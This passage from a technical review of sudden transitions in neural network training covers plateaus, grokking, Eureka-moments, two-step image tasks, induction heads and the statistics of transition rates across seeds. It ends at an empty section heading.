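# Sudden transitions in neural network training: long plateaus, abrupt generalisation and variation across random seeds

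## What is a sudden transition in training, and how does it differ from grokking?

A sudden transition is a rapid improvement in a neural network's performance after a long plateau in training. During the plateau, performance barely changes from a middling level for hundreds or thousands of updates. The network then learns the task in a small fraction of that time. Researchers have seen such transitions in small networks that do arithmetic, in image classifiers and in language models. If they repeat the training with a different random seed, the transition may come much earlier, much later, or not at all before they stop the run.

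### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the network computes a score for each one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The error in these probabilities is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples.

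An optimiser, commonly Adam or its variant AdamW, adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate controls its size. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. It may take one step or many thousands, depending on how many examples each update uses. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

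Experimenters keep some examples, called validation or test data (the distinction hardly matters here), out of training. Performance on these examples shows whether the network has learned a rule that carries over to new cases or has only memorised its training examples. Two runs with the same settings can still go differently because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. The random seed is the number that fixes both.

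Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and combine them through attention. For each token, attention scores all the tokens it can draw on and takes a weighted average of their contents. The weights are again a softmax of the scores, so token j gets exp(sⱼ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all these tokens, where sⱼ is its score and τ is the attention temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and 56% at a temperature of 8.

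### A plateau in numbers

A network that gives each of K possible answers the same probability, 1/K, has a loss of −ln(1/K) = ln K: 0.69 for two answers, 2.30 for ten and 4.57 for ninety-seven. Plateaus occur at these values. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 weights to give the last digit of the sum of two digits, a task with ten possible answers. The loss stayed near 2.30 and then fell sharply, at an epoch that ranged from about 320 to 760 across ten seeds.

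The K answers may be only some of the possible answers. In the task of *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), part of the input narrows the answer to a group of K candidates and a further clue picks out the right one. The loss fell to about ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for thousands, and then dropped sharply to nearly zero. For K from 3 to 36, the plateau loss was 1.01 ± 0.02 times ln K. This match is close enough to conclude that during the plateau the network had learned which candidates were possible but ignored the clue and guessed evenly among them. A simpler rule like this, which lowers the loss without fully solving the task, is called a partial solution.

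### Jumping together, and jumping late

In the simplest case, performance on training and validation data improves at the same moment. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, called this a Eureka-moment. In their experiments, which included images that pose a two-step task, both losses levelled off for hundreds of epochs and then fell together. Until then, the network was still failing on its training examples, so it had not overfitted.

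Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer to read sixteen numbers and output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 17). Every step used 256 freshly drawn sequences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise, and training loss and test loss were practically the same. The loss still plateaued and then dropped abruptly. Early on, the network got the first output right, which only requires copying, but got most of the others wrong. Memorisation of a fixed training set therefore cannot explain the delay in this sort of transition.

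Grokking is a sudden transition in which a network memorises its training data before it generalises. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking* to describe what they saw in small transformers trained on part of a table of results, like a multiplication table with half its entries missing. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to catch up.

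A network's weights keep changing after it gets every training example right, because the optimiser still has loss to reduce. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* that a correct answer can still have a loss. For example, if a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the remainder over nine others, its accuracy on that example is 100%, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.69.

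The validation loss helps to tell the two patterns apart. In Ootani's runs, it stayed at the value that guessing would give. In Power and colleagues' division run, it rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before falling, as one would expect from a network that has memorised its training examples and gives confident wrong answers on everything else.

Grokking depends on the size of the training set as well as the task. Power and colleagues found that the long delay before generalisation was typical of training sets close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and validation curves ran closer together. Tian and colleagues use four outcomes from earlier work: both accuracies rise at about the same time, validation accuracy rises much later, only training accuracy rises, or neither does. A run stopped while both accuracies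 are still on a plateau counts as "neither", though both might have risen together if training had continued.

Authors also use the word "grokking" loosely. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that a result counts as more grokking-like when the gap is longer, the training performance nearer perfect and the jump more abrupt. By that standard, Ootani's title applies the term loosely to the addition runs described above. In those runs, the training loss sat on the same plateau as the validation loss, and training accuracy led validation accuracy only briefly and by at most a few tenths. They are much closer to Eureka-moments than to the million-step run of 2022. Ootani counts any run that reaches good validation accuracy as having grokked, so comparing "grok-rates" between papers requires checking which pattern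 each paper counts.

It is also unclear how far grokking extends beyond small algorithmic datasets. Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that is trained on most of its text only once. They found no point at which the model as a whole went from memorising to generalising, but they did find what they call local grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts settled and accuracy on a matched group of benchmark questions jumped only later. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they grouped the questions by the step from which the model answered them consistently correctly, so accuracy in each group will rise around that step more or less by construction.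 The lag between texts and questions is harder to explain this way, but it is a looser notion of grokking than the one from 2022.

### Jumps between models, and jumps made by the measure

A third kind of graph looks similar and means something else. It plots the final performance of several models against their size, and an ability seems to appear only above some size. Each point is a separate, finished training run, so the graph shows a difference between models, and no single network need have jumped during its training. Researchers often call this emergence, a word that they also apply to changes with more data or more training steps. (The "aha" remarks in the answers of reasoning models are different again, being text from a network whose weights stay fixed while it answers.)

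One objection to all such jumps is that they are produced by the measure used. Accuracy counts each example as either right or wrong, so the probability of the right answer can rise slowly for a long time without changing accuracy, then overtake the probabilities of the other answers on many examples at once. This objection is somewhat persuasive for grokking, because Jeffares and van der Schaar cite earlier work in which plots of the loss look much less striking than plots of accuracy. It is less persuasive for joint transitions, because Hoffmann and colleagues saw rapid changes in continuous measures as well, and the plateaus at ln K appear in the loss itself.

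### Rates, times and unfinished runs

Experimenters commonly use two measures to compare settings. The transition time is the step or epoch at which a run first passes a chosen performance threshold. The transition rate is the share of runs that pass it within the training budget, the number of steps or epochs after which the experimenter stops. Hoffmann and colleagues call this share the Eureka-ratio, and researchers studying grokking usually call it the grok-rate. If T is the transition time and B is the budget, the transition rate is the probability that T ≤ B, so both measures describe the same distribution.

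Neither number means much without its threshold and budget, which vary between papers. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026), for example, uses a stricter threshold and a far longer budget than Ootani does.

| Work | Threshold (validation or test accuracy) | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | 99% | 100,000 steps, up to 1,000,000 in some experiments |
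| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70% | 300 epochs on the image tasks |
| Ootani | 70% | 1,200 to 1,500 epochs |
| Hampton and colleagues | above 95% | 50,000 epochs |

Hoffmann and colleagues set their threshold at 70% accuracy because a network that has learned only one of the two steps in their image task, and guesses at the other, gets 40–55%. But the choice of threshold can change the results. In one of Ootani's settings, the transition rate is 90% with a threshold of 70% accuracy, and it falls to 70% for the same runs with a threshold of 80%.

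Whether a run makes the transition can depend heavily on the training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained an image transformer under nine learning-rate schedules with four seeds each. Within 300 epochs, 4 of the 36 runs made the transition. With 3,000 epochs, all four seeds did so under every schedule. From the shorter experiment alone, one might conclude that the network usually cannot learn the task, when it usually needs longer training. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that near the edge of the conditions that allow grokking, random fluctuations can determine whether a run groks within 150,000 steps.

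Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the event of interest, which here is the transition. We know only that its transition time exceeds the training budget, and it may be infinite. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues found that no network generalised within the budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. The networks might have generalised with more training, or they might never have done so.

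Censored runs complicate average transition times, because the average usually covers only successful runs. In one of Hampton and colleagues' settings, 8 of 25 runs crossed the threshold, at an average of 37,350 epochs. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 each gives 45,952, which is the restricted mean, the average of the smaller of T and B. It still underestimates the full average, since the unfinished runs needed more than 50,000 epochs, but it includes them. A single failure can raise it substantially. In another of their settings, nine of ten runs crossed at an average of 911 epochs, and the restricted mean is 5,820.

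Leaving failed runs out of the average can even reverse a comparison. With default settings, 7 of 10 image transformers in the main experiment of Hoffmann and colleagues made the transition, on average at epoch 207. With a much higher attention temperature, only 3 of 10 did, but on average at epoch 175, so the higher temperature looks faster. Counting each failure as 300 epochs gives restricted means of about 235 for the default and 262 for the higher temperature, which makes the default faster. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the average must be read together with the rate of successful transitions.

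A network may also fall back after first crossing the threshold. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 ordinary two-layer networks. All of them passed 95%, but 22 later fell to 95% or below at some checkpoint, and 23 were above 95% at the end. Making the transition is therefore a separate outcome from being able to do the task at the end of training, and a researcher who stops each run at its first success will observe only the transition.

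### How much ten runs can tell

Many published transition rates are based on ten or fewer runs. The usual textbook interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly with so few runs. If all ten succeed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which concerns repeated tests of AI agents, recommends the Wilson interval, whose coverage stays close to the stated level with as few as three runs.

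The idea behind it is to ask which true rates p would make the observed share p̂ unsurprising, and to keep every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The unknown p now stands inside the square root, where the textbook formula has p̂. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows, rearranging gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

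(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 10 runs, the centre is (0.7 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.644 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. For 8 in 10, it runs from 49% to 94%. Hoffmann and colleagues report both results in their main experiment, 7/10 for the default network and 8/10 for one whose learning rate rose more gradually at the start. The difference of one run is too small to show that the gradual increase helped. Even 10 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

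Ootani treats differences below about 30 percentage points as noise when there are ten seeds per setting, which seems a sensible rule of thumb. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 70% and 80% requires roughly 300 runs per setting.

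## What happens when an image model gets feedback on only the second of two steps?

Some questions require a network to first work out something that the training data don't label. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that such hidden steps cause many long plateaus, including some in language models. This is hard to test on real text, because nobody knows which steps each example requires, and many examples require only one. The team therefore built images for which both steps are known.

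### Two digits and two pieces of clothing

Each image has four quadrants. The top-left and bottom-right quadrants each hold a handwritten 1 or 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The other two each hold a picture from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing and accessories. The correct answer is the class of the top-right picture if the digits are the same, and the class of the bottom-left picture if they differ. Each digit is randomly coloured red or blue, but the colour doesn't affect the correct answer.

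One example image has a red 1 at top left, a blue 1 at bottom right, an ankle boot at top right and a bag at bottom left. The digits match, so the answer is "ankle boot". If a blue 2 replaces the blue 1, the answer becomes "bag", although neither clothing picture has changed. In training, the network receives only the image and the final label, so it isn't told that the digits matter or which picture the label describes.

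Hoffmann and colleagues write such a task as p(y|x,z)·p(z|x), where x is the image, y the answer and z the location of the picture that counts. Comparing the digits gives p(z|x), and classifying the clothing at that location gives p(y|x,z). The probability of an answer is the sum of this product over the two locations:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, top right)·p(top right|x) + p(y|x, bottom left)·p(bottom left|x)

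The loss is −ln p(y|x), with no separate term for z. Suppose a network recognises the boot and the bag perfectly but does not use the digits. The best it can do is give each location a probability of 0.5, so "ankle boot" gets 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Using only one digit does not help, because a 1 at top left occurs equally often with each location. The loss can fall below 0.69 only if the network uses both digits together.

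### A fixed guess

The main model was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It learned to classify the clothing early on, and then its accuracy stalled at about the level expected of a network that ignores the digits. If a network classifies clothing pictures with accuracy *a*, it is right with probability *a* when it picks the correct picture and about 0.1 when it picks the other one, since the two pictures sometimes belong to the same class. If it picks each picture half the time, its overall accuracy is 0.5*a* + 0.05, which is 50% for *a* = 0.9 and 55% for a perfect classifier. Both are well below the 70% threshold.

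When each location is correct half the time, accuracy cannot show whether the network has a fixed preference, because any way of choosing without the digits scores the same. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore made the top-right picture correct in 65% of images. Accuracy on the plateau rose, and they concluded that the network had learned to choose top right every time. With a = 0.9, always choosing top right gives 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for choosing evenly and 54% for choosing top right at random in 65% of images.

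In the paper's notation, the network first learns p(z), the overall frequency of each location, and uses it in place of p(z|x). Without using the digits, it minimises its loss by giving the top-right location a probability of 0.65 on every image. Accuracy counts only the most probable answer, so this is scored as choosing top-right every time. Measurements inside a network stuck on the plateau show that it can also tell a 1 from a 2, but it does not combine the two digits into a location.

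### The ResNet comparison

Within 300 epochs, 7 of 10 vision transformers made the transition, on average at epoch 207 (standard deviation 47). These runs used the best of nine learning-rate schedules for this model, so the figure does not reflect careless tuning. The successful runs ended at about 89% accuracy. Some other seeds had still not made the transition after 1,000 epochs, although every tested run eventually did with much longer training.

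Hoffmann and colleagues gave the same task to a ResNet with a similar number of weights. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image and has no attention. It passed the threshold in all 10 runs, each time at epoch 3. The difference between passing in 7 of 10 runs and in 10 of 10 could easily be luck, since a gap that large arises by chance about one time in five. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference between epoch 3 and epoch 207.

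The ResNet's reported accuracy on this task, 99.4%, is oddly high. It is above what networks normally reach on Fashion-MNIST and closer to what they reach on handwritten digits. But the contrast with the transformer does not depend on this figure. In a harder variant, described below, the ResNet reached a more ordinary 91% and still passed the threshold in all four runs, at about epoch 4, while the unmodified transformer failed in all four.

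Convolutional networks may still have trouble with other two-step tasks. The abstract of the 2023 version limits the claim about them to "the tasks we studied", and an earlier experiment shows why the limit matters. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) arranged four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit pointed to one of the other three (0 to 3 meant top right, for instance), and the label was the digit it pointed to. Two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a VGG, reached 100% on ordinary test images.

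Zhang and colleagues then trained the networks on images in which certain digits never appeared in certain places, such as 1, 2 or 3 at top right, and tested them only on the missing combinations. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell below chance. In training, a pointer of 0 had never gone with the answers 1, 2 or 3, and the networks had learned to rule out those answers for that pointer. The test is harsh, because that rule held for every training example, but it shows that a network can get every ordinary example right without a general procedure for choosing a picture and then reading it. The validation images of Hoffmann and colleagues follow the same distribution as their training images, so the ResNet's quick success doesn't show which kind of solution it found.

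### How hard the comparison is

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the rule that links the two steps. These are the results for the unmodified vision transformer:

| Variant | Rule | Runs that passed 70% | Average epoch of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or clothing | Same digits: name the clothing at top right; otherwise name its colour | 4 of 4 | 12 |
| Top if above | Two clothing pictures in the same column: classify the top one; otherwise the bottom one | 4 of 4 | 14 |
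| Same colour | Two digits of the same colour: classify the digit at top right; otherwise the one at bottom left | 4 of 4 | 92 |
| CIFAR indicators | Two photographs, both of cars or both of birds: classify a digit; otherwise a piece of clothing | 3 of 4 | 188 |
| Main task | Same digits: classify the clothing at top right; otherwise at bottom left | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| No fixed position | Same digits: classify the clothing in the top row; otherwise in the bottom row; digit and clothing swap sides at random | 0 of 4 | – |
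| Digit grouping | Both digits from {1, 2} or both from {3, 4}: classify the clothing at top right; otherwise at bottom left | 0 of 4 | – |

Hoffmann and colleagues conjecture that whether and when the transition happens depends largely on how hard the first step is, and that this depends on how easily the network can extract the features it must compare. Position and colour are easy to extract, because the transformer receives each patch's position along with its content and can read a colour from a single patch. The shape of a digit is harder to extract. The photographs of cars and birds differ in their typical colours, which probably makes the two classes easier to compare than they might seem.

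The two variants at the bottom of the table are the best evidence for this, because they keep the same clothing classes and mainly change the comparison. If the true transition rate were still 70%, four runs in a row would fail less than 1% of the time. If it were 40%, the low end of the interval for 7 in 10, they would fail 13% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the variants are harder, but four runs are too few to show that the transformer never learns them. In the variant without fixed positions, 3 of 4 runs passed the threshold with a modified softmax.

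All three versions of the transformer they tried, each with four seeds, failed at digit grouping. They expected better settings or a different architecture to solve it. They report no ResNet result for this task, so it is unclear whether it is hard for transformers in particular or for image networks in general.

Digit grouping makes the comparison harder in two ways. The network has to tell four shapes apart instead of two, and it has to treat a 1 and a 2 as equivalent although they look different. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), a study of vision transformers that judge whether objects are the same or different, reports that a deficiency in either perceiving the objects or relating them to each other can completely prevent a model from learning this judgement. This suggests that either difficulty with digit grouping could be enough to block learning.

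The results for the easier variants are less clear-cut. Hoffmann and colleagues call the same-colour task very easy, but its transition times have a mean of 92 epochs and a standard deviation of 60, so at least one of the four runs must have taken quite a long time. The same-colour task also has an easier second step, because the network classifies digits instead of clothing.

The "colour or clothing" variant fits the conjecture least well. The network has to compare the same two kinds of digit as in the main task, but it makes the transition at epoch 12 instead of 207, so the difficulty of the comparison is unlikely to explain the difference. The transition may come earlier because both answers concern the same picture, so the network does not have to move its attention to a different part of the image depending on the digits. Hoffmann and colleagues do not discuss this variant when they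 explain what makes a task hard, and their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### What the second step gives away

The closest later work on images also suggests that the second step matters. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) used a grid in which a handwritten digit points to one of six rows, each holding four photographs of planes or cars. Under one rule, the label depends on whether the class of the leftmost photograph in the chosen row is in the majority in that row. A vision transformer with about 86 million weights learned this from the label alone. Under another rule, the label depends on whether the number of photographs of that class in the row is odd or even. Transformers with 22 million to 632 million weights all stayed at chance on this rule.

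The pointer works the same way under both rules, so finding the row cannot be the only difficulty. Lotfi and colleagues explain the difference between the rules by how much a part of the image can reveal about the label. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of patches that together carry at least a given amount of information about the label, and they expect tasks with a higher degree to be harder to learn. Under the majority rule, even one photograph from the right row carries some information, but when the label depends on whether a count is odd or even, three of the four photographs carry none, because the fourth can always flip the answer.

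By this measure, the clothing task is easy to begin, because the picture at top right is informative about the label on its own. The transformer uses it to reach 50% without the digits. The measure fits the height of the plateau well, but does not by itself explain why learning the rest takes another 200 epochs.

The network learned the task when Lotfi and colleagues also trained it to produce a sketch that kept only the selected row, with the running odd-or-even count written on it. This fits the idea that the obstacle was missing feedback on the intermediate steps. But the sketch helps with both choosing the row and counting, so we can't tell which kind of help the network needed. Lotfi and colleagues report no transition times or spread across seeds, and the runs at chance are censored, meaning that they ended before any transition was seen.

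Hoffmann and colleagues also suggested that a well-known jump in image generation was a two-step case. The jump occurred while training ControlNet, a method that makes an image generator follow a guide picture, such as an outline. Between training steps 6,100 and 6,133, the generated images suddenly began to match the guide. *CtrLoRA* (2024) attributes this partly to the random starting weights of the network that reads the guide picture. When a pretrained network replaced that network, the images alternated between following the guide and ignoring it, with no single jump. This weakens the case for a hidden step as the whole explanation, but it fits the narrower conjecture about readable features, since a pretrained network provides usable features from the start.

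### Photographs and pretrained models

To see whether the effect was limited to small, simple pictures, Hoffmann and colleagues built a version of the task from ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Two dog photographs replaced the digits. If the two were identical, the network had to classify the picture at top right, and otherwise the one at bottom left. An ordinary vision transformer made no transition and reached 41% accuracy, about what a network would score if it classified 81% of the photographs correctly but guessed which of the two to classify. A vision transformer with a modified softmax made the transition at epoch 131.

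Each version appears to have been run only once. The successful run shows that the jump can occur with real photographs, but one run of each is not enough to compare them.

Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests these findings on images, and no direct replication seems to exist. Research on sudden transitions has mostly been on other tasks. Gopalani and Hu's 2025 examples of recent progress on abrupt learning in transformers were in-context learning, parity, Markov chains, grammar and matrix completion. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) does use images, but it studies grokking rather than two-step tasks. It reports that more images per class shorten the delay before generalisation, while smaller patches lengthen it.

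A much larger model improved gradually on another two-step task. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model with 7 billion weights plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. On plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. Three independent seeds were all between 73% and 76% at step 30, a far narrower spread than among the small transformers.

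This is consistent with the plateaus in the clothing task, because the pretrained model could already sometimes do both steps, so training had correct answers to reinforce from the beginning. Ye and colleagues chose their tasks partly for this reason. Half of their training questions also asked directly about the first step, such as which point was the lowest, so the model got feedback on that step too.

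## Which algorithmic and language tasks show the same pattern?

Plateaus and jumps also occur in tasks without images, and in some of these the height of the plateau can be calculated in advance. The cleanest example is the selector task that Mihir Sahasrabudhe designed for *Marginals Before Conditionals* (March 2026). Each input has a six-character base string B and a two-character selector z. Every base string has K possible four-character answers, and the selector determines which one is correct. A small transformer with about 600,000 weights has to output that answer.

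### A choice among K answers

The entropy of the answer, −Σ p ln p over the possible answers, measures how uncertain it is. If only the base string is known, all K answers are equally likely and the entropy H(A|B) is ln K, which is about 2.30 for K = 10. If the selector is also known, one answer has probability 1 and the entropy H(A|B,z) is 0. The lowest loss a network can reach equals this entropy, so it is ln K if the network ignores the selector and 0 if it uses it. The plateau is at ln K, so K determines its height.

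A larger K also lengthens the plateau, apparently only because it means more training examples. With 1,000 base strings, raising K from 3 to 36 increased the number of examples, D, from 3,000 to 36,000, and the wait for the loss to fall below half of ln K grew from 450 to 8,750 steps. When Sahasrabudhe kept D at 10,000 by using fewer base strings for larger K, the wait was about 1,600 steps for K = 5, 10, 20 and 36.

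The number of steps before the transition grew roughly as dataset size D to the power 1.19, so twelve times as many examples took about 19 times as many steps. If the network had to train on each example a fixed number of times, the power would be 1. Each step used 128 examples, so the network had trained on each example about 19 times before the transition with the smallest dataset and about 31 times with the largest. Sahasrabudhe does not explain the difference.

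Most of these runs use a single seed. Where Sahasrabudhe tried three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was 22% to 71% of the mean. A 19-fold increase is far too large to be seed noise, but a modest effect of K could easily have gone unnoticed. The exponent is also uncertain, since a separate comparison of architectures gave 1.70 for transformers. That comparison found the same plateau and jump in recurrent networks and in networks without attention, so the pattern isn't specific to transformers.

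Sahasrabudhe tested 200 base strings separately to check whether the network learned them one at a time, with the average hiding many small jumps. Halfway through the wait, the network's accuracy was below 80% on every one of them.

At a later checkpoint with K = 20, just before the end of the wait, average accuracy was 51%, but only 1.5% of the base strings had passed 80%. The network was improving on nearly all of them together, since about half would have passed 80% by then if it had been learning them one at a time. This suggests that it was learning a shared way to use the selector. With K = 10, it still took about 1,000 steps, from about step 1,400 to step 2,400, for the share of base strings above 80% to rise from under 5% to over 80%.

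### Missing numbers in a matrix

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, found a similar jump in a task whose answers are numbers and, unlike those in the selector task, can be nearly right. They gave a small version of BERT, a transformer design normally used to fill in missing words, 7 × 7 matrices with about 30% of the entries blanked out, and trained it to output the complete matrix.

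The blanks can be worked out because each matrix has rank at most two, which means every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. A multiplication table is a simpler case, with rank one. If one row is 1, 2, 3 and another is 2, 4 and a blank, the blank must be 6.

The loss, measured as average squared error, stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply, although every step used 256 new matrices. During the plateau, the network copied the visible entries and put 0 in the blanks. To confirm this, Gopalani and colleagues filled the blanks with 0.44, and the network returned about 0.44. It also copied random matrices that had no low-rank structure.

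The height of this plateau can also be calculated. Each entry is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where the four numbers are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and have an average square of 1/3. Always answering 0 therefore gives an expected squared error of 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.222, and the measured error on the blanks was 0.224. No other fixed guess would do better, because the entries average 0.

After the drop, the error on the blanks was about 0.013. Some attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) now drew on entries in the same row as the blank, and others on entries in the same column. When Gopalani and colleagues made every head attend evenly to the whole matrix, the error rose to 0.218, almost back to the plateau. The same change made no difference to the network before the drop. This suggests that during the drop the network mainly learned where to attend, though how the finished network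 calculates the missing numbers is still unknown.

### Repeated text in language models

The overall loss of a language model averages over many kinds of text, so a jump in one ability may barely show in it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known exception in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied in-context learning, the use of information earlier in the input to predict what comes next, in 34 transformers during training. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th.

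In models with more than one layer, the average loss at position 50 was less than 0.15 higher than at position 500 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens the difference was about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The overall loss had no plateau, only a small bump in its curve where it briefly fell faster.

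Induction heads formed in the same period. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, an induction head makes B more likely. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head, attends to a token whose record matches the current token and copies the token it attends to.

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, models were better after the change at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

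The two changes could coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. A one-layer transformer normally cannot form an induction head, and its in-context learning hardly improved. They then let attention match tokens partly by the preceding token, so that one layer was enough to form an induction head. One-layer models now showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning.

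This is good causal evidence for small models. For the largest ones, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints and ran no removal experiments. Some other change, such as layers beginning to work together, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement.

Later work in controlled settings supports the link. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a small artificial task fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. They derived this for a minimal task and a modified transformer, so it may not hold for ordinary language models.

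In-context learning sometimes emerges and then fades with further training, so the steady 0.4 reported in 2022 is not a general rule. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues set out to explain this in *Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, presented in 2025.

### A model with three adjustable numbers

Neither result explains why an induction head should form so abruptly. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024; first posted in 2023) proposed an explanation based on a much smaller task. The input has eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item. The network has to find the item of the same class as the target and give its label, which is one of 32. For classes that never appeared in training, the network can get the answer only from the input.

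A network with two attention layers and a classifier first learned to guess at random among the eight labels in its input, which raised its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The course of training was very similar across six seeds.

Reddy reduced the network to three numbers that all start at 0. Call them a, b and c. The first-layer attention from each label to the item before it grows with a, the second-layer attention from the target to the matching label grows with b, and c measures how well the classifier recognises labels. With N labels in the input and M in total, the loss is:

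ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

where z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 2N) and y = b·e^a/(e^a + N).

At the start, z and z′ are both 0 and the loss is ln M, or 3.47 for 32 labels. Raising c on its own increases z′ but leaves z at 0. The model then rules out labels that are not in the input, and the loss falls slowly towards ln N, which is 2.08. While c is 0, changing b has no effect, and the same is true of a while b is 0. As c grows, b starts to affect the loss, and then a does too. Increasing any one of them now strengthens the effect of the others, and the loss drops quickly.

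This predicts that the network will have trouble if raising c first brings no benefit. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels, all present in every input. The last term of the loss then vanishes, and picking a label from the input is no better than guessing. Only two of six seeds learned the task, while the other four got stuck at a worse solution. The Wilson interval for the success rate is wide, from about 10% to 70%, but the result contrasts with the reliable learning seen with 32 labels.

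In Reddy's task, the partial solution helped the network reach the full one, but partial solutions don't always help. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token's probability depends on the previous token. The transformers first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then based their predictions on how often each token had occurred in the input, and then abruptly switched to using which tokens tend to follow which. The paper gives evidence that the simpler solutions delayed the final one.

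### Grammar in BERT

BERT also changes abruptly when trained on ordinary text, and here the change is clear in the overall loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on Wikipedia and books with three seeds. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

During this drop, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, and shortly afterwards the model became much better at BLiMP. This test requires it to score an acceptable sentence higher than a similar unacceptable one. The order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible.

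Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

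With the penalty applied throughout, neither change was clearly visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for complex grammar. That seems too strong, since the penalised model still scored 67% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The seven-point difference is also only about twice its standard error. The experiment shows that the attention pattern contributes to the jump, but more of it is not always better. Rewarding it throughout made the loss much worse. A short early penalty improved the loss slightly, but this advantage faded with longer training.

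### Do all these tasks hide an intermediate step?

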